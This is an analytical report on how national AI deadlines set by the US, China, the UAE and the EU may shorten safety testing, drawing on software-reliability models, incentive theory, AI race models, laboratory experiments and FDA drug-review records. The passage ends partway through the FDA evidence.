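# National AI deadlines and their effect on safety testing in government and AI companies

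## Which AI dates governments have set, and what counts as corner-cutting

A national AI deadline is a date that a government, or one of its agency heads, announces for the arrival of an AI system, a capability or a level of use. In 2017, China set itself dates for AI. More recently, the US president gave the Energy Department 270 days to demonstrate a working scientific AI platform, and the United Arab Emirates promised to move half of its government operations to AI agents within two years. A fixed date limits the time for the safety review that such systems commonly have to pass. A safety review is any test, evaluation, audit or approval meant to find dangerous faults before or during use.

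Do such dates cause officials and companies to drop safety work they would otherwise have done? An agency that never planned to test its chatbot does not drop any tests because of a deadline, and an agency short of time can miss the date, hire more testers or launch something smaller instead. An on-time launch after little testing therefore does not by itself show that the deadline reduced testing.

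### The kinds of date

A delivery date is a date by which an agency must launch a system or show that it works. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), signed on 24 November, set a series of deadlines for the Genesis Mission, a programme to join the US national laboratories' computers and data into one AI platform for science. It gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the computers, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the Secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge. The Secretary must meet federal security standards throughout, but none of these dated steps is a test of the platform for dangerous faults.

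Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set more delivery dates on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects", among them AI agents for battle management and a chatbot service for three million staff, had six months to reach a first demonstration by users. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, a deadline that recurs with each new model. A third deadline is harder to classify because it was for removing a restriction. Officials had 180 days to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's contracts for AI services, so that a supplier's own usage rules could not limit lawful military work. In its client alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expected the new terms to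 clash with suppliers' usual safety guardrails.

Adoption targets concern how many people, firms or offices use AI by a given year, whatever the system. China's cabinet, the State Council, set the largest in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It calls for a "penetration rate" above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and above 90% by 2030. Eight Chinese departments added a plan for factories, summarised in Ma's *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech* (2026). By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models at work in manufacturing, 100 industrial datasets, 500 application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The United Arab Emirates has promised to use AI agents that decide and act on their own in 50% of government sectors, services and operations, according to the Dubai Media Office's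 *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (April 2026).

Some governments have set a year by which they aim to lead the world in AI. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with interim steps in 2020 and 2025. It also set a target for the size of the core AI industry at each step, which is easier to check than leadership: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. China's current five-year plan is vaguer about AI. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the AI Plus tasks include no numbers, and the nearest measurable goal is for core digital industries to grow from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP by 2030.

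Safeguard dates, by contrast, are dates by which a safety rule, test or protection must be in force. In the 2017 Chinese plan, the State Council also wanted initial AI laws and a capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025. The European Union has the most detailed set of safeguard dates, in the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, bans on eight practices took effect in February 2025 and a ninth, on "nudification" apps, follows in December 2026. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, were to start on 2 August 2026 but were postponed. The European Parliament voted for the postponement by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the EU Council approved it at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light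 for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, while the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI kept its date of August 2026.

| Issuer | Wording | Date | Measure | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's State Council, 2017 plan | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | 2030 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan, related industries above 10 trillion | None attached to the goal |
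| China's State Council, AI Plus | Penetration of smart devices and AI agents above 70%, then above 90% | 2027 and 2030 | A percentage, with no method of counting | None attached to the target |
| Eight Chinese departments, according to Ma | AI in manufacturing | 2027 | 3–5 models, 100 datasets, 500 scenarios, 1,000 enterprises | None reported |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, as translated by EUCLERA | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP | 2030 | Share of GDP | None; the indicator is "anticipatory", not "binding" |
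| Trump administration, Genesis Mission | "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" | 21 August 2026 | One challenge on which the platform works | None; depends on available funds |
| Department of War, Pace-Setting Projects | First demonstration by users | 9 July 2026 | Monthly progress; speed of deployment | Future funding depends mainly on usage and impact |
| Department of War, model updates | Latest models deployed "within 30 days of public release" | Rolling | Days since release | A primary criterion in choosing suppliers |
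| United Arab Emirates, according to the Dubai Media Office | Agentic AI across 50% of government | April 2028 | Share of sectors, services and operations | Leaders assess ministers on their speed |
| European Union, according to Mills | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI apply | 2 December 2027, formerly 2 August 2026 | Legal duties in force | None for lawmakers who move the date |

### What makes a date bind

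Some of these dates put more pressure than others on the people who have to meet them. A date puts strong pressure on people when outsiders can measure the result, a named person is responsible for it, leaders have promised it publicly, and missing the date has consequences for someone.

Nobody can show that a government missed a deadline unless its target can be measured. China aims to be the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, but officials could argue either way about whether it has succeeded. The State Council's 70% target is also unclear because it doesn't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, firms, machines or something else. Officials who can meet a vague target by counting generously have less need to rush a system past its safety reviewers.

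Governments make a general aim someone's responsibility by naming who must meet it. The Energy Secretary is responsible for the Genesis Mission, and each Pace-Setting Project has a single accountable leader who must show progress monthly to the Deputy Secretary. A public promise also makes delay embarrassing for whoever made it. For example, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Emirati prime minister, said his government would be the first in the world to deploy AI agents on this scale.

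Lateness has the most serious consequences in the Pentagon and the Emirates. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to rank a wider group of projects "by speed and impact" and to base most future funding on measures of use and mission impact. The Emirates will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they carry out the change. The Emirati target is the only date in the table that visibly has all the binding features. It still stood in late November 2026, when Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 companies had joined the effort. The plan allows for some review, since the rollout is to proceed in phases based on "continuous performance and impact assessment". Unlike the two-year limit, however, none of the phases has a published date.

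The Genesis order is much less strict. It requires the Secretary only to seek to demonstrate something, so a failed attempt still complies, and the duty lapses if funding is unavailable. China's five-year plan is less strict still on this point. It assigns responsibility for its "binding" indicators, which include forest cover and years of schooling, but for its "anticipatory" indicators, including those for digital industries, it provides only for a favourable environment.

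Written penalties can still understate the pressure to meet a target. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described modern five-year plans as high-level guidance with flexibility about how to achieve it. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in the same collection that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard for electricity supply or actual demand. Both accounts can be right, because a target that is flexible in Beijing may be strict for county officials whose promotion depends on it. The last column of the table is therefore best read as a minimum measure of the pressure.

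### What counts as corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means omitting, shortening, waiving or postponing a safety review, or overriding its result, without evidence that the risk has fallen. The definition depends on what the reviewers examined and what they could have found, and the number of days they took is only a rough guide to that.

Suppose a ministry plans to test an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits, spending four weeks on whether its answers are right and then four on whether an outsider can trick it into revealing claimants' data. If two teams run these tests at the same time, the ministry saves a month without dropping any of them. Hiring more testers or automating the repetitive checks is equally harmless. The ministry can also safely launch an assistant that knows only office addresses and opening hours and has no access to claimants' files, because it carries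 less risk and needs less testing. The ministry cuts a corner if it skips the data test to meet the minister's deadline. It also cuts a corner if it moves that test to the month after launch, because claimants bear the risk in the meantime.

Even when teams test in parallel, they may have to repeat a test. If the developers rewrite the assistant after the accuracy team reports, the security team will have tested an outdated version. Unless the schedule has slack, meaning spare time or staff to absorb a delay, somebody has to choose between repeating the security test and meeting the deadline.

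A waiver gives official permission to skip a requirement, but using one can still be corner-cutting. Hegseth's memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Waiving a form that duplicates another form does not reduce safety. The board would be cutting a corner, however, if it waived operational testing, which is testing in realistic conditions with the people who will use the system, when nobody had other evidence that the system works for them. The memorandum also calls for quick "reciprocity" in security authorisations, so that one office accepts an approval that another has already given. This is sensible when both offices use the same software in the same way, but much less so when the first office used it to summarise memos and the second wants it for choosing targets.

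The 30-day limit for new models is also hard to judge. Thirty days may be enough to check a writing assistant but far too short for a system that advises commanders. Good test results for an earlier model are weak evidence about its successor, which may behave quite differently. The limit therefore doesn't prove corner-cutting, but it leaves less spare time for testing.

### Other causes, and how to isolate the date

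Even where reviewers demonstrably did less, something other than the deadline may be the reason. Four such alternative causes, called confounders, recur around national AI deadlines.

Competition gives companies a reason to release models early whether or not a government has set a date. The Pentagon has linked this competition to government deadlines by making rapid delivery of new models a criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that shortens its tests may therefore be responding to the Pentagon, its competitors or both.

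Rivalry between states is just as hard to separate from the effect of a deadline, because it is usually the stated reason for the deadline. President Trump opened the Genesis order by describing a "race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The 2017 plan from China's State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition, and Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the DigiChina collection, found the same framing and urge to accelerate in both countries' current plans. Officials who believe they are in a race might hurry a review even without a deadline.

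An office that loses half its testers to budget cuts will test less, whether or not it faces a deadline.

The remaining confounder is dislike of regulation, which is hard to separate from the effect of deadlines in the Pentagon memorandum. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend). The memorandum introduced the dates, the waiver board and this view of testing on the same day, so if testing shrank afterwards, an investigator could not tell from the timing alone which of them was the cause.

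The European postponement shows that safeguards can be delayed without a deadline for AI, so deadlines should not be blamed for every delay. Lawmakers put off the AI Act's risk-management duties by 16 months, as one might fear they would under pressure to deliver an AI system, but no system was due. Parliament's stated aims were to prevent legal uncertainty and help companies comply, and the surrounding talk was of simplification and competitiveness. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, judged in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only bought itself more time.

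One way to isolate the effect of a deadline is to compare a project that had one with similar work that did not. If two projects share an agency, a budget and a political leadership, and reviewers did less only on the project with a deadline, the shared conditions cannot explain the difference. Clean comparisons are rare. The Pentagon's seven Pace-Setting Projects, for instance, are hard to compare with the department's other AI work because Hegseth also told every military department and command to name at least three projects to follow them quickly. Governments may also set dates for the projects they care about most, which differ from the rest in other ways.

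A change in review as the date approaches is often better evidence of a deadline's effect, because budget cuts and hostility to regulation should reduce testing all year round. If approvals cluster in the last weeks, and the late ones receive less scrutiny or later prove to have more faults, the deadline is the more likely cause. Researchers can sometimes treat this as a natural experiment, using a rule or date they did not set to compare cases that are otherwise alike. They still have to show that the late cases were otherwise like the earlier ones, since teams with troubled systems tend to finish last.

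Waiver requests, minutes of launch meetings, and engineers' objections and the replies to them can also cite the deadline as the reason for cutting corners. These documents come closest to showing what the people involved were thinking, but an official who wanted to skip a test anyway may use the deadline as an excuse, and a careful one may write nothing down. A document written before the decision is stronger evidence than a recollection after an accident, and it is stronger still if the same office had carried out the same test when no deadline was near.

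## What models and laboratory experiments predict about deadlines

Testers cannot finish checking a benefits assistant until developers have finished building it, so if development overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the lost weeks come out of the test period. A team can lose much of its testing this way without anybody proposing to test less. According to DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a newsletter summary of a research review, researchers have reported the effects of time pressure most often in quality assurance, perhaps partly because testing is traditionally the last phase of work.

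### What eight lost weeks of testing cost

How much harm the lost weeks do depends on how quickly testers find faults. In 1979 Goel and Okumoto proposed what became the best-known formula for this. They assumed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still in the system. If there are *a* faults at the start, and testers have found m(t) of them after t weeks, then

dm/dt = b(a − m)

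where b measures how fast testers find each fault. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the solution, m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), which leaves a·e^(−bt) faults undiscovered.

Suppose a ministry's assistant starts with 100 faults and b is 0.1, so that testers find roughly a tenth of the remaining faults each week. After 20 weeks, 13.5 faults remain. If the developers deliver eight weeks late and the deadline stays the same, the testers have only 12 weeks and 30.1 faults remain. Cutting the testing time by 40% more than doubles the number of remaining faults. If users run into faults at the same rate as testers did, the chance of a first week without a failure drops from 28% to 6%.

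Testing should still stop at some point, because the testers find 9.5 faults in the first week but only 1.4 in the twentieth, and every week costs money. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) sets out Goel and Okumoto's method for finding the release date with the lowest total cost. If each fault left in the system costs 10 and each week of testing costs 10, the total cost after T weeks is 1000·e^(−0.1T) + 10T. This is lowest at about 23 weeks, when one more week of testing would save only as much as it costs.

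| Weeks of testing | Faults remaining | Total cost | Cost to a manager who bears half the cost of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30.1 | 421 | 271 |
| 16 | 20.2 | 362 | 261 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 335 | 268 |
| 23 | 10.0 | 330 | 280 |
| 28 | 6.1 | 341 | 310 |

Suppose there is a deadline at week 12, with a single penalty for missing it. Release at week 12 costs 421 and release at week 23 costs 330, so a manager who wants the lowest cost will meet the deadline only if the penalty is above about 91. If the penalty instead grows with every week of delay, about 20 a week is enough. In this example, if each week before launch costs more than 100, the lowest-cost choice is not to test at all, because even the most productive early testing saves no more than 100 a week.

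However, managers rarely bear the whole cost of the faults they leave behind. When an assistant wrongly tells people that they don't qualify for a benefit, the claimants lose the money, and the official who approved the launch may have moved to another post by the time anybody notices. A manager who bears only half the cost of faults would release after about 16 weeks without a deadline. Bringing that release forward to week 12 would take a penalty of only about 10, roughly a ninth of the penalty needed when the manager bears the whole cost.

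In the same example, testing ends 11 weeks before the date that would be best for everyone. The manager's small share of the costs accounts for seven of those weeks, and the deadline for the other four. An investigator could easily overestimate the deadline's effect by attributing all 11 weeks to it.

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the formula's assumptions, which include a constant rate of discovery for each fault and instant, perfect repairs. Real repairs can introduce new faults, and developers who retrain an AI model to remove one unwanted behaviour may introduce another, so some tests have to be repeated. Testers may also find faults slowly at first, while they learn how the system works. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes an S-shaped curve that allows for this, in which a(1 + bt)e^(−bt)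 faults remain. With the same a and b, cutting testing from 20 weeks to 12 raises the remaining faults from 41 to 66. The comparison with the first formula is rough, because an analyst would estimate b separately for each curve. Both curves also count every fault equally, whether it is a spelling mistake or a leak of claimants' files.

### Rewarding what leaders can measure

The manager in the worked example knows what the faults will cost. In practice that cost is usually unknown, but anyone can see whether the system launched on time. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them.

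In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, but also wants care and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. The builder doesn't mind working a certain number of hours, and for a fixed wage will divide them however the homeowner asks. If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so the builder spends all the hours on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, so the best contract in their model has no such bonus. They offered this as an explanation of why home renovation contracts seldom include bonuses for punctuality. Commercial building contracts often do include them, which they attributed to commercial buyers being able to specify and monitor quality more easily.

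Their more general result covers cases in which the two tasks compete less completely. The best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly additional effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours, and the employer should then reward speed less. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer can reward speed more. This may be the case for developers who write automatic tests as they build, since the tests catch faults and save them time later.

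The Emirates and the Pentagon both reward speed, contrary to the advice to weaken rewards when tasks compete. The model implies that such rewards will draw effort away from safety reviews unless somebody can measure the quality of the reviews about as well as the date. As an alternative to weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, under strong incentives, and the rest to another. This is a good argument for a separate testing office, provided that its head is not also responsible for meeting the launch date.

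Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers a single choice by a worker, but an organisation under pressure then has to set its next schedule. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, simulated this process for the lending centre of a British bank, using the bank's data, interviews and observation. When there was more work than staff could handle, employees worked overtime and spent less time on each customer. In the simulation, the shorter time then became the accepted standard, so a temporary staff shortage permanently damaged quality.

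A ministry could also make shortened testing its norm if it cut testing to 12 weeks to meet one minister's deadline and then planned 12 weeks for the next system. If testing never returned to its earlier length, the deadline's effect would be hard to detect by comparing reviews just before it with later ones, because the two would look alike.

### Can harsher deadlines reduce shortcuts?

Austin (2001) argued in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* that slack in a schedule does not always protect quality, and that managers can sometimes eliminate shortcuts by setting tighter deadlines. He used "shortcut" to mean a flaw that a developer knowingly leaves in the software to stay on schedule, and that the manager cannot see.

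The model by Basten and colleagues is a game between two developers with the same manager. Each has an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and neither knows how tight the other's deadline is. A developer whose deadline is unrealistic can admit to being late or take a shortcut. A developer who is late when the colleague is on time loses C through damage to their career. Poor software damages the firm's reputation, and both developers lose Q₁ if one takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do.

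Suppose you expect the other developer to be honest about being late. If you admit to being late, you look bad only when the other developer's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p, so your expected loss is (1 − p)C. Taking a shortcut instead loses you Q₁, so honesty is better when p is above 1 − Q₁/C. With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. Below it, developers meet every unrealistic deadline with a shortcut, so tighter schedules lead to more shortcuts. Above it, lateness is common enough to carry little stigma, and both developers can admit to it.

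But they may not. If you expect your colleague to take shortcuts, you will be the only one who is late if you don't, and with these numbers a shortcut is still your better choice however high p is. Harsh deadlines make honesty possible in this model, but the developers still have to trust each other not to take shortcuts.

Austin acknowledged that deadlines can do harm. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts his example of a team that was late with software for a new manufacturing plant. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system. They met their deadline, but the plant shut down a few months later, which cost more than a delay would have. Austin advised managers to plan with realistic estimates that include slack, but to give developers earlier dates that few of them regularly meet.

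*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests of the model, with German students finishing a software development course. In one experiment, 48 students played the game in pairs for money over 48 rounds. In the other, 124 students did small web programming tasks over 11 rounds. The researchers varied how often deadlines were unrealistic and counted the shortcuts students took.

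| Experiment | Share of deadlines meant to be unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract game, 48 students | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming tasks, 124 students | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

In the abstract game, students who faced an unrealistic deadline were far more honest when such deadlines were common. Their odds of choosing high quality were 11.34 times as high when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic as when 40% were. In the programming experiment, the odds were only 2.06 times as high. Basten and colleagues concluded that their results support the model, though with a higher threshold than it predicts.

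The second experiment looks much less favourable when judged by total shortcuts, shown in the last column of the table. Students with unrealistic deadlines took shortcuts less often at 90% than at 40%, but they had so many more of these deadlines that total shortcuts rose from 92 to 127 in 352 tasks. The total matters most to the people who use the software. The statistical support is also weaker than the odds suggest, because choices by the same pair over many rounds are not independent. When the researchers compared pairs, the trend held in the later rounds of the abstract game but was not significant in the programming experiment (p = 0.173).

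National AI deadlines fit Austin's conditions poorly. His argument depends on lateness being common and forgivable, but a leader who has publicly promised a date will not easily forgive missing it. The Genesis order fits them better because a failed attempt still complies. Austin's developers also hide their shortcuts from their manager, whereas a board that grants waivers does so openly, and removing the stigma of lateness among engineers would not stop the board from granting them.

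### A fixed date compared with a race

Much of the theory about haste in AI development concerns competition between rivals rather than deadlines. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

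A deadline differs from a race because it doesn't move when a rival slows down. Two racing firms could both test for another month and keep their relative positions, but two agencies with the same launch date would both be late. A deadline also puts no pressure on a team that is comfortably ahead of schedule, while a firm in a race can always gain by increasing its lead. A government that wants more testing can relieve the pressure of its own deadline by postponing it, but only the rivals, or someone with power over all of them, can relieve the pressure of a race.

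Recent models examine when rivals would slow down voluntarily. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms may race or pace themselves. Pacing roughly means that the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

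Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing requires a hazard of at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If safety research moves at half of top speed and α − β is 0.1, firms can sustain pacing only if a constant hazard is at least 5% a year.

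That calculation would change if both firms also had a contract with a delivery date. If being late meant losing the contract, a late firm would lose it whether or not its rival had paused, so the rival's restraint would no longer make a pause safe. The Pentagon's 30-day limit for new models might have this effect on the last stage of review, although firms can still decide when to release a model.

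The models differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that this information increases the risk, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to undercut it on safety, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching and can speed up when a rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also treats poor monitoring as a danger. When risk is high relative to profit, its firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and if they cannot see each other clearly, they end up in a war of attrition.

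*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes competition between firms from two other reasons to hurry. Firms discount future profits, and they ignore the part of a disaster's cost that falls on others. Both reasons would still apply to a developer with a delivery date but no rivals. The halved cost of faults in the worked example is a small case of the second reason.

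In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race of this type. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game had no deadline, but after five rounds it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

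The data did not support the main hypotheses, which the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the rival's last move had the strongest effect, and an unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 1.9. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. If people do mainly copy their rivals, a deadline alone may not explain why a race becomes unsafe.

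### Goals and cheating

An official who is about to miss a deadline can also falsely claim that a system is ready. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether having a goal makes such claims more likely. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was told only to do its best, another had a goal of nine words a round, and a third had the same goal and was offered $2 each time they met it. Only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached nine words.

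The students then checked their own work, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed that nobody could compare their reports with their workbooks, but the researchers had hidden matching letters in both. In the group without a goal, 10.5% overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with a goal and 30.2% of those with a goal and money. Students overstated most often when they were just short of nine words. Those who had made exactly eight valid words claimed nine in 15% of cases without a goal, 34% with a goal and 48% with a goal and money.

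Adding money to the goal made no statistically significant difference. If that result carries over to national deadlines, a public date could encourage false reports of success even when it carries no penalty, as with most of the Chinese targets. But the evidence that an unpaid goal increases cheating is weak. The difference in the share of students who cheated was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. Most students in every group were honest, and Schweitzer and colleagues thought the effect might disappear where others can check the results.

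Two of these researchers later co-wrote a broader critique of goal setting, *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). It accepted that hundreds of studies had found that specific, challenging goals improve performance, but argued that managers set them too freely and overlook systematic side effects. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed goal-setting theory, replied that year that the critics relied on selected anecdotes and neglected most of the research. The critics responded with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

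The two camps were partly arguing about different outcomes. Goals can make people produce more and also make some of them lie about what they produced. Lying matters more in safety testing, because a false report that a system passed can put it into use, while a slow, honest report only delays it.

A later paper, *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, extends the cheating result by proposing that a series of hard goals wears down people's self-control, and with it their honesty. If so, a time limit that restarts with each new model would be worse than a single deadline of the same difficulty.

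### Trials of time pressure in testing and review

Experiments on testers have found more favorable effects of deadlines. In a trial by Mäntylä and colleagues, published in 2014, 54 people reviewed software requirements and wrote test cases, with and without time pressure. Time pressure raised the amount they achieved per hour by 1.28 standard deviations in writing tests and 0.65 in reviewing requirements. The researchers found no significant drop in the total they achieved or in their motivation.

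Testers can find more faults per hour and still leave more in the system. In the worked example, testers who stop after 12 weeks have found an average of 5.8 faults a week, compared with 4.3 for those who continue to week 20. The shorter test has the higher rate because the easy faults are found first, but it leaves more than twice as many faults in the system. The trial's finding about totals is therefore more useful for safety than its finding about hourly rates. It suggests that people can work faster for a while without missing more, though a sample of 54 could be too small to detect a modest loss.

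In 2013, Mäntylä and Itkonen tried a different response to short schedules with 130 students who tested software by hand. Five testers with two hours each found 71% more defects than one tester with no time limit, in about the same total working time. A ministry short of time might therefore keep its testing intact by hiring more testers. But extra testers cannot shorten some tests, such as a trial that has to follow claimants for a month to see whether the assistant's advice was right.

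Other studies of time pressure have had mixed results, which Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014) described as paradoxical in *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development*. They noted a widely accepted view that performance rises with pressure up to a point and then declines. Experience may shift that point. According to DX, experts either do better under time pressure or suffer less from it than novices do.

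### From students to ministries

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and the participants could not renegotiate the deadline. Basten and colleagues noted that earlier studies of time pressure ignored the fact that people can ask for an extension. They let students in their own study admit to being late, but the students could not warn the manager months ahead, ask for more staff or launch half of the system. In a ministry, these options may determine whether a late project loses any testing. The experiments are better evidence of what people do in the final hours, when those options are no longer available.

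The students also did almost no harm to anyone else. Unsafe players in the race experiment risked only their own winnings, and a false word count cost the researchers a few dollars. Some officials would be more careful if a shortcut could deprive a family of its income. Others might be less careful, because the harm would affect strangers and happen after the officials had left their jobs. We cannot tell from the laboratory results which reaction is more common, and paying students more would not help, since they would still be risking only their own money.

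The laboratory experiments also leave out authority. A student who took a shortcut made the decision alone, whereas a government tester usually writes a report that a more senior official can accept, delay or overrule. That official may have promised the date in public and may also control the tester's next promotion. But testers may have a legal right to block a launch, a professional reputation to protect or an auditor who will read their files. Schweitzer and colleagues expected this kind of accountability to reduce cheating, but they did not vary it. Records of real decisions, such as drug approvals in the weeks before a statutory deadline, can include these pressures, but researchers cannot assign those deadlines at random.

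## What agency records show about decisions made under deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under time limits for new drugs since 1992. It had none in the previous two decades, when drug companies and patients' groups complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on each drug within a fixed time. The limit is six months for "priority" drugs, which treat conditions that existing drugs treat badly or not at all. For standard drugs, it was 12 months at first and has been 10 since 1997. The agency was expected to meet the limit for nine drugs in ten, and it could have lost tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed.

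Each drug's review period starts when the company applies, so at any moment some drugs are in their first month of review and others are in their last. This helps separate the effect of the deadline from confounders such as budget cuts.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The time limits clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug's chance of approval was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its month-six level. Before 1992, the chance had been lower in month six than in month four or month eight.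 When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, their peak moved too, which is hard to explain by anything except the limit.

It is much harder to establish whether the late approvals were worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, first reported that they were. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline ("near-deadline drugs") with all the others. Near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. But the 95% confidence intervals ran from 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and from 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings, so the true effect could have been slight or very large.

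FDA economists disputed the data, and the agency published its own. By the FDA's count, five of 88 near-deadline drugs (5.7%) had left the market for safety reasons by the end of 2007, compared with six of 226 others (2.7%). The FDA added new black-box warnings to 11.4% of the near-deadline drugs and 8.4% of the rest. Both differences are in the same direction as in the original study, but either could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19 and p = 0.395). There were so few withdrawals that one drug could change the rates substantially. If the FDA had approved the painkiller Vioxx two months sooner, the withdrawal rates would have been 4.6% for near-deadline drugs and 3.1% for the rest.

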